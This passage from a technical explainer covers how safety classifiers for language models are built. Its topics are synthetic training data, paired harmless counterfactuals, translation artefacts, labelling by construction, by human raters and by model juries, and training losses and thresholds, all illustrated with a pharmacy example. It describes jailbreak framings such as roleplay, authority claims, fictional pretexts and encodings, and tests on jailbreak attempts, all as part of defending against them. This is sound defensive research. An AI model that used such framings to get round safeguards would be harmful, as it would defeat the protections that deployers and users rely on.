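*ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google's classifier for images, extends the grid with branching lists. Each list divides a broad topic into subtopics, and the generator combines the most specific subtopics with a place, a context and an image style. An image model then produced about 10,000 pictures for each of three policies, and the team added 120,000 real pictures from the web.

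The team also generated pictures from prompts that the first ShieldGemma misclassified, using a much larger model as the reference. Without these borderline cases, F1 fell from 93.7 to 91.3 for dangerous content and from 85.0 to 82.3 for violence. It did not change for sexual content.

### A harmless twin for every kind of harm

Unlike the identity swap, which changes a word but keeps the label, the paired counterfactuals in *HaloGuard 1.0* change the label while keeping the wording as similar as possible. They are meant to keep the classifier from learning keyword shortcuts, such as blocking every message that contains "mg".

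Astroware AI's generator starts from a style anchor, which is a prompt from a collection of real and benchmark texts. The anchor supplies the length, tone and everyday vocabulary. In a single call, the generator writes a harmful prompt and a matching harmless one in that style. One cell for the pharmacy is "dose for a relative, direct request, ordinary prose".

| Role | Text |
|---|---|
| Style anchor | hi is it ok if my mum picks up both orders, shes in town anyway |
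| Block | hi my mums 81 and her kidneys are bad, how much metformin should she have tonight |
| Allow | hi my mums 81 and her kidneys are bad, does the metformin leaflet mention kidneys |

Both messages contain the same age, illness, medicine and missing apostrophe, so the classifier has to tell them apart by what the customer wants, since one asks for an amount and the other asks about the leaflet. A question about returning a parcel would be just as harmless, but it wouldn't work as a twin because the classifier could still separate the two messages by the word "metformin" alone. "Am I right that the leaflet gives one tablet for someone like her?" would be too close to the request for an amount, because it mentions the leaflet but still asks for a personal dose.

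HaloGuard's twins follow stricter rules. Each takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as legal, historical, journalistic or clinical, and its specification names four to six real laws, cases, agencies, datasets or incidents. A search-backed check confirms that these exist, and during development it corrected errors in about 3% of the citations. The specification also forbids operational detail, so that the harmless examples don't become instructions for causing harm.

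The one-to-one rule applies to subcategories, so an individual harmful record doesn't need its own partner. In the pool Astroware AI used to assemble the corpus, 231,231 records have a link to a partner.

The nine angles could give the classifier a new shortcut. If every harmless question about metformin came from a nursing student or a journalist, the classifier could learn to allow anything that mentions coursework, and an attacker would then only have to claim to be a student.

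*HaloGuard 1.0* addresses this by applying the same wrappers to both sides. A wrapper is either a frame around a request, such as a roleplay, a claim of authority or an educational pretext, or a mechanical change to the request's format or encoding. The pharmacy could set both metformin messages inside a story about a village chemist. The story would then neither make a novelist's question look suspicious nor excuse a request for a dose. More than 60 framing patterns are approved for training, and 74,419 records in the pool carry at least one. Mechanical changes account for another 210,396 counts, and 25,558 records have both a framing pattern and a mechanical change.

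Anthropic's blanket rule against ciphers is simpler to enforce, but it blocks harmless uses that HaloGuard's approach is meant to classify by their content.

The two constitutional pipelines also differ on how close harmless examples should be to the boundary. Sharma and colleagues advise developers to keep "benign" queries generated by automated red teaming away from the boundary, because those near it make the data noisy. Astroware AI deliberately places nearly half of its corpus near the boundary.

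The borderline pictures in *ShieldGemma 2* are evidence that difficult examples can help. But Google labelled those pictures with a separate model, while Anthropic labelled its harmless conversations by how they were generated. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that examples near the boundary help when their labels are right, and that labels assigned by how an example was generated are most often wrong there. HaloGuard uses a model to check most records against the constitution, which should reduce such errors. But Astroware AI reports no classifier trained without the pairs, so how much they contribute is unknown.

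### Artefacts of generated text

Generated prompts tend to be grammatical, explicit and similar in style, and a classifier can come to rely on those features. Besides the style anchors, *HaloGuard 1.0* uses a second rewriting step that makes some records sound more human. When choosing anchors, Astroware AI samples evenly across sources and limits the weight of large ones, so that one collection doesn't determine the style of the whole corpus.

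Astroware AI gives no measurement of how much the corpus still differs from real traffic. A developer could estimate the gap by training a model to distinguish generated messages from real ones, much as *Fence* uses a second model to improve its texts. The more accurate the model is, the larger the gap.

Astroware AI found that language models also tend to write about one length band more than requested. If the instructions asked for equal numbers of short, medium and long prompts, and every text came back one band longer, the corpus would have no short prompts. The pipeline therefore requests a larger share of shorter texts than the corpus should contain, and it protects terse, fragmentary prompts from being lengthened. This matters for the pharmacy, where "metformin 81yo how many" is a plausible message.

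Translation caused a more serious error because an early version of HaloGuard's pipeline translated only the harmful prompts. Non-Latin script then appeared mainly in harmful examples, so the classifier blocked "the weather is nice today" in Chinese with almost complete confidence. Astroware AI now translates each harmful prompt and its harmless twin into 46 languages.

Adding translations without limits increased harmless translations to 65.6% of the pool and caused the classifier to catch fewer harmful prompts on English benchmarks. The pipeline now caps the number of examples each subcategory can contribute in each language and protects the English originals when it trims the data.

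Translators also leave artefacts of their own, and each needed a separate remedy.

- **Formal prose.** Models tend to turn slang into polished sentences. The translating model now has to name the tone of the original before it translates, and then keep to it.
- **Refusals in other languages.** A Swahili refusal got past a filter that looked for English phrases and entered the data as a harmless prompt. The new filter compares embeddings with those of 16 standard refusals, so it can recognise a refusal without knowing its exact words.
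- **Repetition.** One model's Yoruba output repeated itself in more than 27% of cases. A filter now drops texts that use too few different words or repeat the same pair of words too often.
- **Softened requests.** A model checks whether harmful prompts are still harmful after translation. In a pilot with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate, so Astroware AI switched it off for Amharic and some other African languages.

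Translating both sides has only partly solved the script problem. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly blocks 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, and the larger model blocks 60.7% and 52.6%. The comparable English rate is unclear because Astroware AI reports 4.3% for the smaller model in its text but 22.1% in its table of results by language. If 22.1% is the right comparison, the rates for Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts (22.5%) and for prompts in Arabic script (22.9%) are about the same as for English, so non-Latin script alone would not explain the errors.

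Astroware AI attributes the high rates partly to a shortage of harmful examples, and says the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have the smallest shares of them, at 28.7% and 30.1%. But its own breakdown gives lower shares for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), European languages and Hebrew (26.7%) and Arabic script (27.7%), and the classifier wrongly blocks far fewer safe prompts in all of these. More than two thirds of the Indic examples are harmless, so the label counts alone would not teach a classifier to block Indic text. The cause may be the quality of the translations or how well the base model handles these languages, but the published results aren't enough to tell.

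### Mixing and splitting the corpus

The finished HaloGuard corpus has 1,259,451 records.

| Kind of record | Number | Share | Pharmacy equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% | A request for a relative's dose |
| Harmless, near a boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% | A question about kidneys in the leaflet |
| Harmless, general | 216,137 | 17.2% | A question about delivery times |

*HaloGuard 1.0* keeps two kinds of harmless data to address two kinds of false positive. A classifier may block the leaflet question because it resembles a request for a dose, and examples near the boundary are meant to prevent that. It may also block an ordinary message for an unrelated reason, such as angry wording or odd formatting. The general examples address this second error, and some intentionally use roleplay and other framings common in attacks.

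Before training, a developer sets some records aside to test the classifier on texts it hasn't seen. With generated data, a test text can be worded differently from a training text but have almost the same content. The two metformin messages, for example, might each also appear inside a story and in Hindi, making six records with one origin. If the blocked message is in the training data and its Hindi translation is in the test data, a classifier that has only memorised the message may get the translation right. The test score then overstates how well it handles new requests.

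Assigning records at random would put a test record's twin in the training data about 97 times in 100, because HaloGuard uses 97.45% of its records for training. Searching for identical strings wouldn't reveal this leak, because all six records differ.

Astroware AI therefore assigns each component as a whole to training, evaluation or test. A component contains the original prompt, its counterfactual, all their wrapped and reformatted versions, and all translations. A fixed calculation on the data determines the assignment, so running it again gives the same split. The split has 1,227,290 records for training, 21,710 for evaluation and 10,451 for the final test.

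This keeps examples related to the training data out of the test set, but the test prompts still come from the same constitution and generators. If those generators never produce prompts like "metformin 81yo how many", both sets will lack them, and the test score won't reveal the gap.

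## Deciding which label each example gets

Suppose the pharmacy tells its generator to write a message from a customer who wants a dose for a relative, and the generator returns this:

> My mum is 81 and starts metformin tonight. Does the leaflet say to take it with food?

The message includes the relative, the age and the medicine that the instruction called for, but the customer asks only for something printed in the leaflet, which the pharmacy's rule allows. If the pharmacy takes the label from the instruction, the message enters the training data as "block". The opposite error can occur if the pharmacy requests a permitted question about the leaflet and the generator writes "The leaflet gives a range of doses. Which end is right for my mum, who's 81?" This customer wants a personal dose, but the label would be "allow".

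A developer can take each example's label from the instruction used to generate it, or have people or other language models label the finished text. Labels taken from the instruction are right only if the generator followed it. Human labels don't depend on that, but they require raters to understand the policy and apply it. Labels from other models are right only if those models interpret the policy as the developer intended.

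### Labels from the instruction

The main advantage of labels by construction is that people don't have to annotate each example. Having three people label each of HaloGuard's 1,259,451 records would require almost 3.8 million judgements, about 44 times as many as NVIDIA's annotators made for Aegis.

Sharma and colleagues rely on the instruction and use a language model to remove refusals. That filter catches only one way a generator can fail to follow the instruction. The question about taking metformin with food would pass the filter because it is not a refusal.

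Google's *ShieldGemma* team took its labels from raters rather than from the instructions given to the generator. The team spread its synthetic texts evenly over four harm types, but in the 4,500 test texts, raters found 895 cases of hate speech, 383 of dangerous content, 360 of sexual content and 239 of harassment, while 2,671 texts broke no rule. These counts suggest that the harm type in an instruction is a poor substitute for reading the text. They don't measure how often the generator failed, because the team also requested harmless texts, added real conversations and favoured difficult cases when choosing what to label. Raters also marked 141 texts as breaking several rules, which a label copied from a single harm type could not record.

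### Labels from people

Three raters judged each text for *ShieldGemma*, and the majority decided. For an assistant's response, they also saw the user's message as context.

A majority vote removes many careless errors. If each of three raters is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, which is 2.8% when *e* = 0.1. But raters' errors are not independent when the policy itself is unclear. Under the pharmacy's original rule, three raters might all have allowed the request for a dog's dose, and their agreement would not have been evidence of what the pharmacy wanted.

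For the first Aegis dataset, Ghosh and colleagues collected at least three independent annotations per item and had a quality team audit 10% to 15% of the data. The annotators' agreement of about 74% seems moderate, and some of it would be due to chance. If the figure means simple agreement on "safe", "unsafe" or "Needs Caution", two people assigning those labels at random, in roughly the proportions of the finished data, would agree about 41% of the time.

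Ghosh and colleagues repeat both figures, 86,736 annotations and 74% agreement, for Aegis 2.0. The annotation total is too low for that dataset, which has 29,048 texts with human labels and would need at least 87,144 annotations at three per text. The total fits the smaller first dataset, and the agreement figure probably comes from it too, so it is unclear how well annotators agreed on Aegis 2.0.

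The Aegis annotators also gave each conversation a single verdict, because judging the prompt and the response separately would have made the task too cumbersome. NVIDIA then used that verdict as the label for the prompt. It reasoned that a prompt in an unsafe conversation either is unsafe itself or drew an unsafe response. This can mislabel an innocent question. If a customer asks what metformin is for, and the assistant also tells her, without being asked, how many tablets to take, the conversation breaks the pharmacy's rule and her question is labeled unsafe.

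### Labels from a jury of models

A response can't take its label from the conversation either, because the assistant may have refused a harmful request. For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues labelled every response in a safe conversation "safe" and sent those in unsafe conversations to a jury of three language models: Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B. A majority vote decided between safe and unsafe, and they kept every harm category that any of the three models listed.

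To build the jury, they tried four models and eight prompt designs. The prompts gave one of four levels of detail about the harm categories, from no description to full lists of allowed and forbidden content, and included either the whole conversation or only the last response. On 2,000 random examples, they compared the labels with those of WildGuard, an existing guard model whose licence kept them from using its labels directly. One of the four models, Nemotron-4-340B, mostly duplicated two of the others, and the jury matched WildGuard slightly better without Nemotron.

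The jury was therefore chosen by comparing candidates with another classifier, WildGuard, rather than with a human reader. GPT-4 had generated 85% of WildGuard's training data. If a candidate misread an example in the same way as WildGuard, the error would have counted in the candidate's favour. The comparison also did not test whether the jury applied NVIDIA's own policy correctly.

Training on the jury's labels still worked far better than copying the conversation's label to the response. Every guard that NVIDIA trained on the jury's labels reached an F1 of at least 0.74 on the responses in WildGuard's test set and at least 0.78 on those in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution. A guard trained on copied labels scored 0.51 and 0.52. An experimental guard trained on WildGuard's labels scored 0.76 and 0.93. The 0.93 is higher than any jury-trained guard's score on XSTest, but it may partly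 reflect both benchmarks' similarity to WildGuard's training data.

Aegis 2.0 also contains 5,200 refusals that Gemma wrote on request, which are labelled "safe" by construction, so this one dataset combines all three sources of labels. Labelling by construction suits refusals better than harmful text, because a model told to refuse a harmful request usually does so, while a model told to write something harmful can fail in more ways.

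### A longer policy for the labeller

A policy detailed enough to settle borderline cases may be too long for anyone to keep in mind. People then rely on intuition, and their labels no longer match the policy. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco instead write a separate constitution for each category of harm and have a large language model read the whole constitution every time it labels a conversation. The harassment constitution has over 300 lines and, like the others, ten parts.

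| Part | Content in the harassment document |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Category code, version, links to outside standards |
| Definition | Abuse or intimidation aimed at a real person or identifiable group |
| Key terms | Three required elements: a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour. If one is missing, the label is negative |
| Evaluation scope | The full conversation, with evidence adding up over several turns |
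| Behaviours | Threats, bullying, stalking, publishing private details and others, each defined |
| Conservatism | How readily to flag in doubtful cases, here only when all three elements are unambiguous |
| Intent and content | One label for what the user is trying to do, another for what appears in the conversation |
| Boundaries | Rulings on neighbouring categories, such as abuse of a person and abuse of a group |
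| Examples | Worked cases with labels and reasons |
| Edge cases | A ruling for every disagreement that the team has investigated |

The separate labels for intent and content avoid the problem with Aegis's single verdict. When a customer asks only what metformin is for and the assistant volunteers a dose, the intent label is negative and the content label is positive. A developer could train an input classifier on the intent labels and an output classifier on the content labels.

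The edge cases accumulate through testing. Models from different vendors label the same conversations. When they disagree, an AI agent looks for the passage in the constitution that left the question open and drafts a correction for a person to accept or reject. Berlin and Swanda treat the disagreement as a fault in the document rather than settling it by vote. The pharmacy could have found the gap about pets in its original rule this way.

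### Do people or models agree more?

The comparison of people with models used 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Four annotators received the same full documents as the models. The table compares three of the annotators with three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each group, it gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which the three did not all agree about the user's intent.

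| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The differences for harassment and hate speech are only about two and four conversations out of 392. For non-violent crime, the people disagreed on about 118 conversations and the models on about 33. The document's rule that piracy is a crime may explain most of that gap. Three of the four annotators did not flag a request to download a copyrighted film, and the collection has about 100 similar cases. If the annotator who did flag them was among the three in the comparison, piracy alone caused about 100 disagreements, which a single reminder of the rule might have prevented.

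Berlin and Swanda also read all 91 cases in which the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed about intent. Some annotators had filed a conversation under a neighbouring category instead of judging each category separately. Others had reacted to alarming language, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without checking the required elements. More training would probably help with the second problem, but the documents change often, and retraining annotators after every revision costs too much, whereas a model can just be given the new text.

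### How much the longer document helps

The main experiment used WildChat, which contains about a million real ChatGPT conversations. For each category, the researchers sampled 200 conversations that Cisco's production system had marked as suspect and 1,000 that it had marked as clean, then weighted the results to match real traffic. Six models labelled every sampled conversation twice, once using a paragraph-length definition and once using the full document. The researchers counted how often each of the other five models disagreed with Opus 4.6. These rows show the range of disagreements per 1,000 conversations.

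| Model | Label | Paragraph | Full document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Harassment, intent | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Harassment, content | 29.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Harassment, content | 66.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hate speech, content | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The study's headline figure, a 57-fold reduction in disagreement, comes from the first row. The last row shows the smallest reduction, about 1.5-fold, and its margins of error (±2.2 and ±2.1) are too wide to distinguish it from no reduction. Disagreement still fell in every combination the researchers tested, and the reduction was largest where a paragraph left the most open to interpretation.

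GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.4 models, still disagreed much more than the others. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus 4.6, Nano was the one that flagged the conversation. It often did so because it had matched a harmful word and ignored the exceptions after it, so a long policy only helps if the labeller can follow it.

Part of the improvement probably comes from narrower categories. The researchers attribute it to explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and anger directed at an AI. Exclusions make more conversations plainly negative, and models usually agree on those. The disagreement rates look small partly because harassment is rare, at about 9 conversations per 1,000 in the traffic used for weighting. Even 1.5 disagreements per 1,000 is noticeable compared with those 9.

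Labels can also be consistent but wrong. Under the first version of the harassment document, labelling missed 65% of the HarmBench conversations that the annotators considered harassment. Of the 26 misses, 17 asked for defamatory stories about named politicians, and the document had excluded political criticism. All four annotators had called 23 of the 26 harassment. Checking whether models agreed would not have exposed this error, because every model that followed the document would have made it. After several rounds of corrections, F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.65, but labelling still missed 48% of the harassment.

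Even with the full documents, the three largest models disagreed 191 times on WildChat. In most of the cases the researchers sampled, each model cited a real provision, but the provisions supported different verdicts. For instance, a ban on slurs can conflict with an exception for education. The conservatism setting was meant to resolve such conflicts, but two readers can interpret "HIGH" differently when deciding how suspicious to be of the same user.

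The evidence has other gaps. Some categories had very few positive cases, as few as 16 for harassment, and each model labelled each conversation only once per definition. Nobody has tested which of the ten parts matter. Cisco has not published the documents, because they describe harmful behaviour in detail. Most importantly, Berlin and Swanda did not train a classifier on these labels, so it is unknown whether the added consistency carries over to a trained classifier.

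### Checking labels by construction

Astroware AI keeps the label from the instruction and then looks for texts that don't fit it. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes six controls:

- a check that the label matches the text and its category
- a check that harmless texts near the boundary contain no usable instructions for causing harm
- filters for refusals and disclaimers
- a filter for empty, malformed or nearly meaningless texts
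- a model that compares a record with the constitution and rewrites it if it has drifted
- logs of rejected and rewritten records, together with a model that has to justify each label and flags the record if it can't

The rewriting step changes the text to fit the label. If the message about taking metformin with food is labelled "block", the step might change the question to "How many should she take?" That would make the label correct, but the pharmacy would lose a harmless message that closely resembles a forbidden one, which is exactly the kind of example needed to train the classifier. Changing the label to "allow" would keep the message.

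The rewriting model skips batches that contain encoded text, because it can't decode them. Skipping them is a small risk when a program did the encoding, because the program doesn't change the meaning. Translation is riskier, because a request keeps its "harmful" label even if the translator has softened it. The model that checks for softening leaves harmless translations alone, because softening doesn't make them harmful.

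In the Amharic pilot, this verifier rejected 29 of 30 apparently accurate translations. It drops a record only after an explicit negative verdict, so uncertainty doesn't explain these errors. With the verifier on, a set of 30 harmful prompts and 30 harmless twins would have shrunk to one harmful prompt and 30 harmless ones. A classifier trained on that data could have learned to treat Amharic script as a sign of safety.

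Switching the verifier off, as Astroware AI did, prevents this, but the remaining filters only check for refusals and repetition, so a softened Amharic request keeps its "harmful" label and passes. Astroware AI doesn't report how many records each control rejected, so it is hard to judge how often such errors occur elsewhere. A developer can find out in advance by running the verifier on a few dozen texts per language that people have already labeled.

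### What wrong labels do to the boundary

The effect of label errors can be calculated under a simple assumption. Take a group of messages that look alike to the classifier, and let *p* be the share of them that really break the rule. Suppose harmless texts get the label "block" at rate *a*, and harmful texts get the label "allow" at rate *b*. The share of the group labelled "block" is then

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

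The first term counts the harmful messages that are correctly labeled, and the second counts the harmless messages wrongly labeled harmful. A classifier that fits its training data well gives the group a score equal to the share of its messages labeled harmful.

If a fifth of harmless messages are wrongly labelled "block" (*a* = 0.2) and every forbidden message is labelled correctly (*b* = 0), the score for a group in which a fraction *p* of messages break the rule is 0.2 + 0.8*p*. This reaches 0.5 at *p* = 0.375. In a group of 1,000 messages with that *p*, the 375 forbidden messages and 125 of the 625 harmless ones are labelled "block", for a total of 500. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 therefore starts blocking when 37.5% of the messages in a group break the rule, instead of 50% as it would with correct labels.

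In general, the effective cut-off is (0.5 − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*) when both error rates are below one half. If the errors are in the opposite direction, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.2, the cut-off rises to 0.625 and the classifier lets more through. If the two rates are equal, the cut-off stays at 0.5.

As long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, a group with more violations still scores higher despite these errors. In the first example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would restore the intended cut-off exactly. A developer needs both error rates to make this correction, and can estimate them by having people reread a sample.

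All of this assumes that error rates are the same for every text, which is rarely true. When a generator is asked for a question about a personal dose and gets it wrong, it tends to write something close, such as a question about the leaflet, rather than something unrelated, such as a question about parcel delivery. Human raters and model juries also make most of their errors near the boundary, where the policy is hardest to apply.

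Suppose careful readers find that 2,000 of the pharmacy's 4,000 examples are harmless. Of these, 100 ask what the leaflet says about doses, and 60 of the 100 are labelled "block". All the other labels are correct. The overall rate *a* is only 60 out of 2,000, or 3%, and the formula gives a cut-off of about 0.485, close to 0.5. But if the classifier can distinguish these questions from other messages, it learns a score of 0.6 for them and blocks them all, though none breaks the rule.

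Moving the threshold no longer solves the problem. Another group of messages, 55% of them forbidden and all correctly labelled, would score 0.55. Any threshold that lets the leaflet questions through would also let that group through.

A general spot check could easily miss the cause. A random sample of 100 of the 4,000 texts would contain one or two of the 60 wrong labels on average, and a reviewer might dismiss them as random errors. Reading 20 of the leaflet questions would turn up about 12 wrong labels. The pharmacy should therefore check each subcategory separately and have reviewers spend most of their time on the permitted texts that most resemble forbidden ones.

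## Training the classifier and setting its threshold

The pharmacy now has 4,000 messages labelled "block" or "allow". A developer usually builds a classifier from them by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means continuing its training on the new examples. The model gives each message a score *p* between 0 and 1, and a loss function converts the gap between score and label into a penalty. The standard loss function for two labels is binary cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −ln *p* for a "block" message and −ln(1 − *p*) for an "allow" message. A request for a personal dose is labelled "block", so its penalty is 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the total penalty.

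The trained model outputs scores, so the developer still has to choose a threshold for turning them into decisions. The written policy rarely helps with that choice.

### Predicting the next word

Sharma and colleagues train their input classifier to predict the next token, as language models already do. A fixed template contains a description of the task, the conversation, and a question about whether any of the conversation is harmful. It ends with the start of the reply, "The dialog was", which the model has to complete with "harmful" or "not harmful". The next token determines the verdict, so the probability that the model gives to "harmful" can serve as the score.

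*ShieldGemma* uses "Yes" and "No" in the same way. Its prompt asks whether a text violates a stated principle, and this formula turns the model's answer into a score:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + *α*) / (exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + exp(LL(No)/*T*) + 2*α*)

LL is the log likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives a word. Google's tests used *T* = 1 and *α* = 0, which reduces the formula to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" 60%, "No" 20% and all other words 20%, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Raising *T* to 2 would lower it to 0.63, and raising *α* to 0.1 instead would lower it to 0.70. Raising either setting pulls scores towards 0.5. When *α* is 0, changing *T* never changes which of two texts scores higher, so a developer could get the same verdicts by moving the threshold instead.

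### Scoring an unfinished answer

To score an answer after every token, Sharma and colleagues add a value head to the output classifier, a small layer that computes the score from the model's internal state. The score at each token estimates whether the full answer will be harmful, given only the part written so far. For an answer of *n* tokens with label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the loss is

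loss = *λ* × (next-token loss on the answer) + the sum over all *n* tokens of BCE(*y*, *p*ₖ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, and *p*ₖ is the prediction at token *k*. The next-token term, weighted by *λ*, limits overfitting by continuing to train the model to predict ordinary text.

The simplest choice for *p*ₖ is the value head's score at token *k*. The alternative is the cumulative maximum, the highest score up to that point. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives the harmless answer "Two tablets have been recalled", in which each word is one token.

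| Prediction used in the loss | Two | tablets | have | been | recalled | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at this token | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.99 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.14 |
| Highest score so far | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 5.04 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the system stops this answer at "tablets". The later scores are low, but the customer never sees the rest of the sentence. The mistake is penalized once in the top row and at every remaining token in the bottom row, which is closer to its real effect.

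The cumulative maximum also suits harmful answers. If the words of "Give her two tablets tonight" score 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, the penalty is 4.88 using each word's own score and 4.63 using the cumulative maximum. The drop to 0.7 at "tonight" doesn't add to the penalty under the maximum, since the system would already have stopped.

The drawback is that the maximum passes a training signal only to the highest-scoring token. In the table's last row, the penalties for the final four words all depend on the score at "tablets", so the model learns nothing from its scores for "have", "been" and "recalled". Sharma and colleagues found that this can make training unstable, and they combine the two predictions:

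*p*ₖ = (1 − *ω*) × (score at token *k*) + *ω* × (highest score so far)

The weight *ω* rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, and the last quarter uses only the maximum. The equal mix in the table occurs three-eighths of the way through training.

Either version penalizes the model for giving "Give" a low score, even though the answer is still harmless at that point. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic addresses this for its linear probes (very small classifiers that reuse the assistant's internal activations) with a loss that gives more weight to the most informative tokens. A probe can then give a harmless opening a low score and change its estimate later.

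Sharma and colleagues used 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts to check whether the earlier output classifier stopped answers in time. When the classifier blocked an answer, they cut the answer off at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold. A judging model found harmful content in 117 of the shortened answers, or 1.17% of all attempts.

### Format, starting model and scale

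Sharma and colleagues trained each classifier in two formats, next-token prediction and a value head. Next-token prediction performed better for both classifiers, by a larger margin for the input classifier. They kept the value head for the output classifier because it makes streaming simpler to implement. They suggest that next-token prediction did better because it resembles the model's original training, adds no new parameters that could overfit, and uses a template that tells the model what the task is. The template complicates the comparison, because some of the advantage may come from describing the policy in the prompt and not from the format.

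In another experiment, they kept the data and training settings fixed and varied the starting model. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, gave better classifiers than a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. They think what the second model had already learned about harm conflicted with the constitution. For instance, it may have learned to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution covers only chemical weapons. A model further trained to be purely helpful also did worse than the base model, so the problem isn't limited to excessive caution.

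Google built *ShieldGemma* from versions of Gemma 2 already trained to follow instructions. That starting point may suit a classifier whose prompt asks it to apply a stated principle, but the team reports no comparison with a classifier built from a base model.

Scale helped Anthropic's classifiers in every form that Sharma and colleagues tried. They compared the share of attacks caught at fixed limits on false positives:

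- **Model size.** Across five sizes of model from the Claude 3 Sonnet series, larger classifiers caught more attacks. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks.
- **Amount of data.** Claude 3.5 Haiku classifiers trained on larger shares of the data caught substantially more.
- **Transformations.** Adding more kinds of transformation generally helped. This experiment used a quarter of the training tokens.

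Model size mattered much less in Google's results. On Google's own test prompts, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.887 for ShieldGemma with 2 billion parameters, 0.894 with 9 billion and 0.883 with 27 billion. On outside benchmarks, the larger two models were on average 1.2% and 1.7% better than the smallest. This may partly be because Google mostly tested ordinary benchmark texts, while Anthropic tested jailbreaks, which are harder to detect. ShieldGemma also started from only 10,500 labelled training texts, which could have limited performance at all three sizes.

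Astroware AI's two models fall somewhere in between. According to the results table in *HaloGuard 1.0*, going from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters reduced the false-negative rate from 9.5% to 7.7% but raised the false-positive rate from 4.3% to 4.7%. The abstract instead gives the larger model a false-positive rate of 3.5% and describes the gain as one in precision rather than recall. These accounts conflict, so it is unclear from the published figures what the extra parameters improved.

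### Policy text left in the prompt

A fully compiled classifier would receive nothing but the text it judges. Two of the systems above fall short of that.

| Classifier | Policy text supplied with each message | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's input classifier | A summary of the rules | "harmful" or "not harmful" |
| Anthropic's output classifier | None described | A score at every token |
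| ShieldGemma | One principle, a sentence long | "Yes" or "No" |
| HaloGuard | None | One or more of 75 labels |

The template for Anthropic's input classifier forbids information that could help cause widespread harm with chemical weapons. Besides the rules on ciphers and unintelligible text, it contains warnings about requests hidden in fiction and cake recipes in which the cake clearly stands for a weapon, as well as an instruction not to be overzealous. It doesn't contain the constitution's headings or its long list of permitted subjects, which the classifier has to learn from examples. The constitution is therefore only partly compiled through training, since some rules are still written in the template.

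Text in the prompt doesn't necessarily affect the verdict. A model that saw the same sentence in every training example could learn to ignore it, because it never helped distinguish one label from another. If the pharmacy later added a rule about pets to such a template, the classifier's verdicts might not change. Meta trained Llama Guard with changing category lists for this reason.

*ShieldGemma* offers indirect evidence that changing the text can work. For the OpenAI moderation benchmark, the team replaced its own definitions with OpenAI's, including one for self-harm, which ShieldGemma does not predict as a separate category. The three models reached F1 scores between 0.805 and 0.821, compared with 0.790 for OpenAI's own moderation service. But the team doesn't report the result with the original definitions, so we can't tell how much the new wording contributed.

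### Labels that name the policy

HaloGuard is also a language model that writes its verdict, but it chooses from a larger set of 75 labels, each of which combines "safe" or "unsafe" with a policy category. It is trained with the ordinary next-token loss on the correct label. If a label has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the label's probability is 0.72 and the loss is −ln 0.72, or 0.33.

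The application receives the safe or unsafe verdict, the main category and the model's confidence in that category. *HaloGuard 1.0* proposes that an application use these to block cyber abuse outright when confidence is high, and to send regulated advice to a larger model or a person when confidence is lower. A single score couldn't support this routing. In the same way, the pharmacy could block a request to double someone's dose and have a pharmacist review a question about missed tablets when the model's confidence is low.

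After training, Astroware AI uses held-out data to set a separate threshold for each label. It can then set thresholds to catch more harm in high-risk categories and to reduce false positives in categories with many legitimate uses. The report omits the thresholds and the source of the held-out data. The source matters because 35% of the generated corpus is harmful, a far higher share than in most real traffic.

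### Smaller models

The classifiers described so far are decoders, the type of model behind chatbots. A decoder reads text from left to right and predicts the next token. An encoder, such as BERT, reads the whole text at once and interprets each word using the words on both sides of it. Encoders can't write answers, but they tend to be small and work well for classification.

Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, built a guard with 67 million parameters from NVIDIA's first Aegis dataset. They first trained an encoder to place texts with the same label close together. Each training step can be pictured with three texts: an anchor, a text with the anchor's label and a text with a different label. The penalty is

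max(0, distance to the same-label text − distance to the other text + 1)

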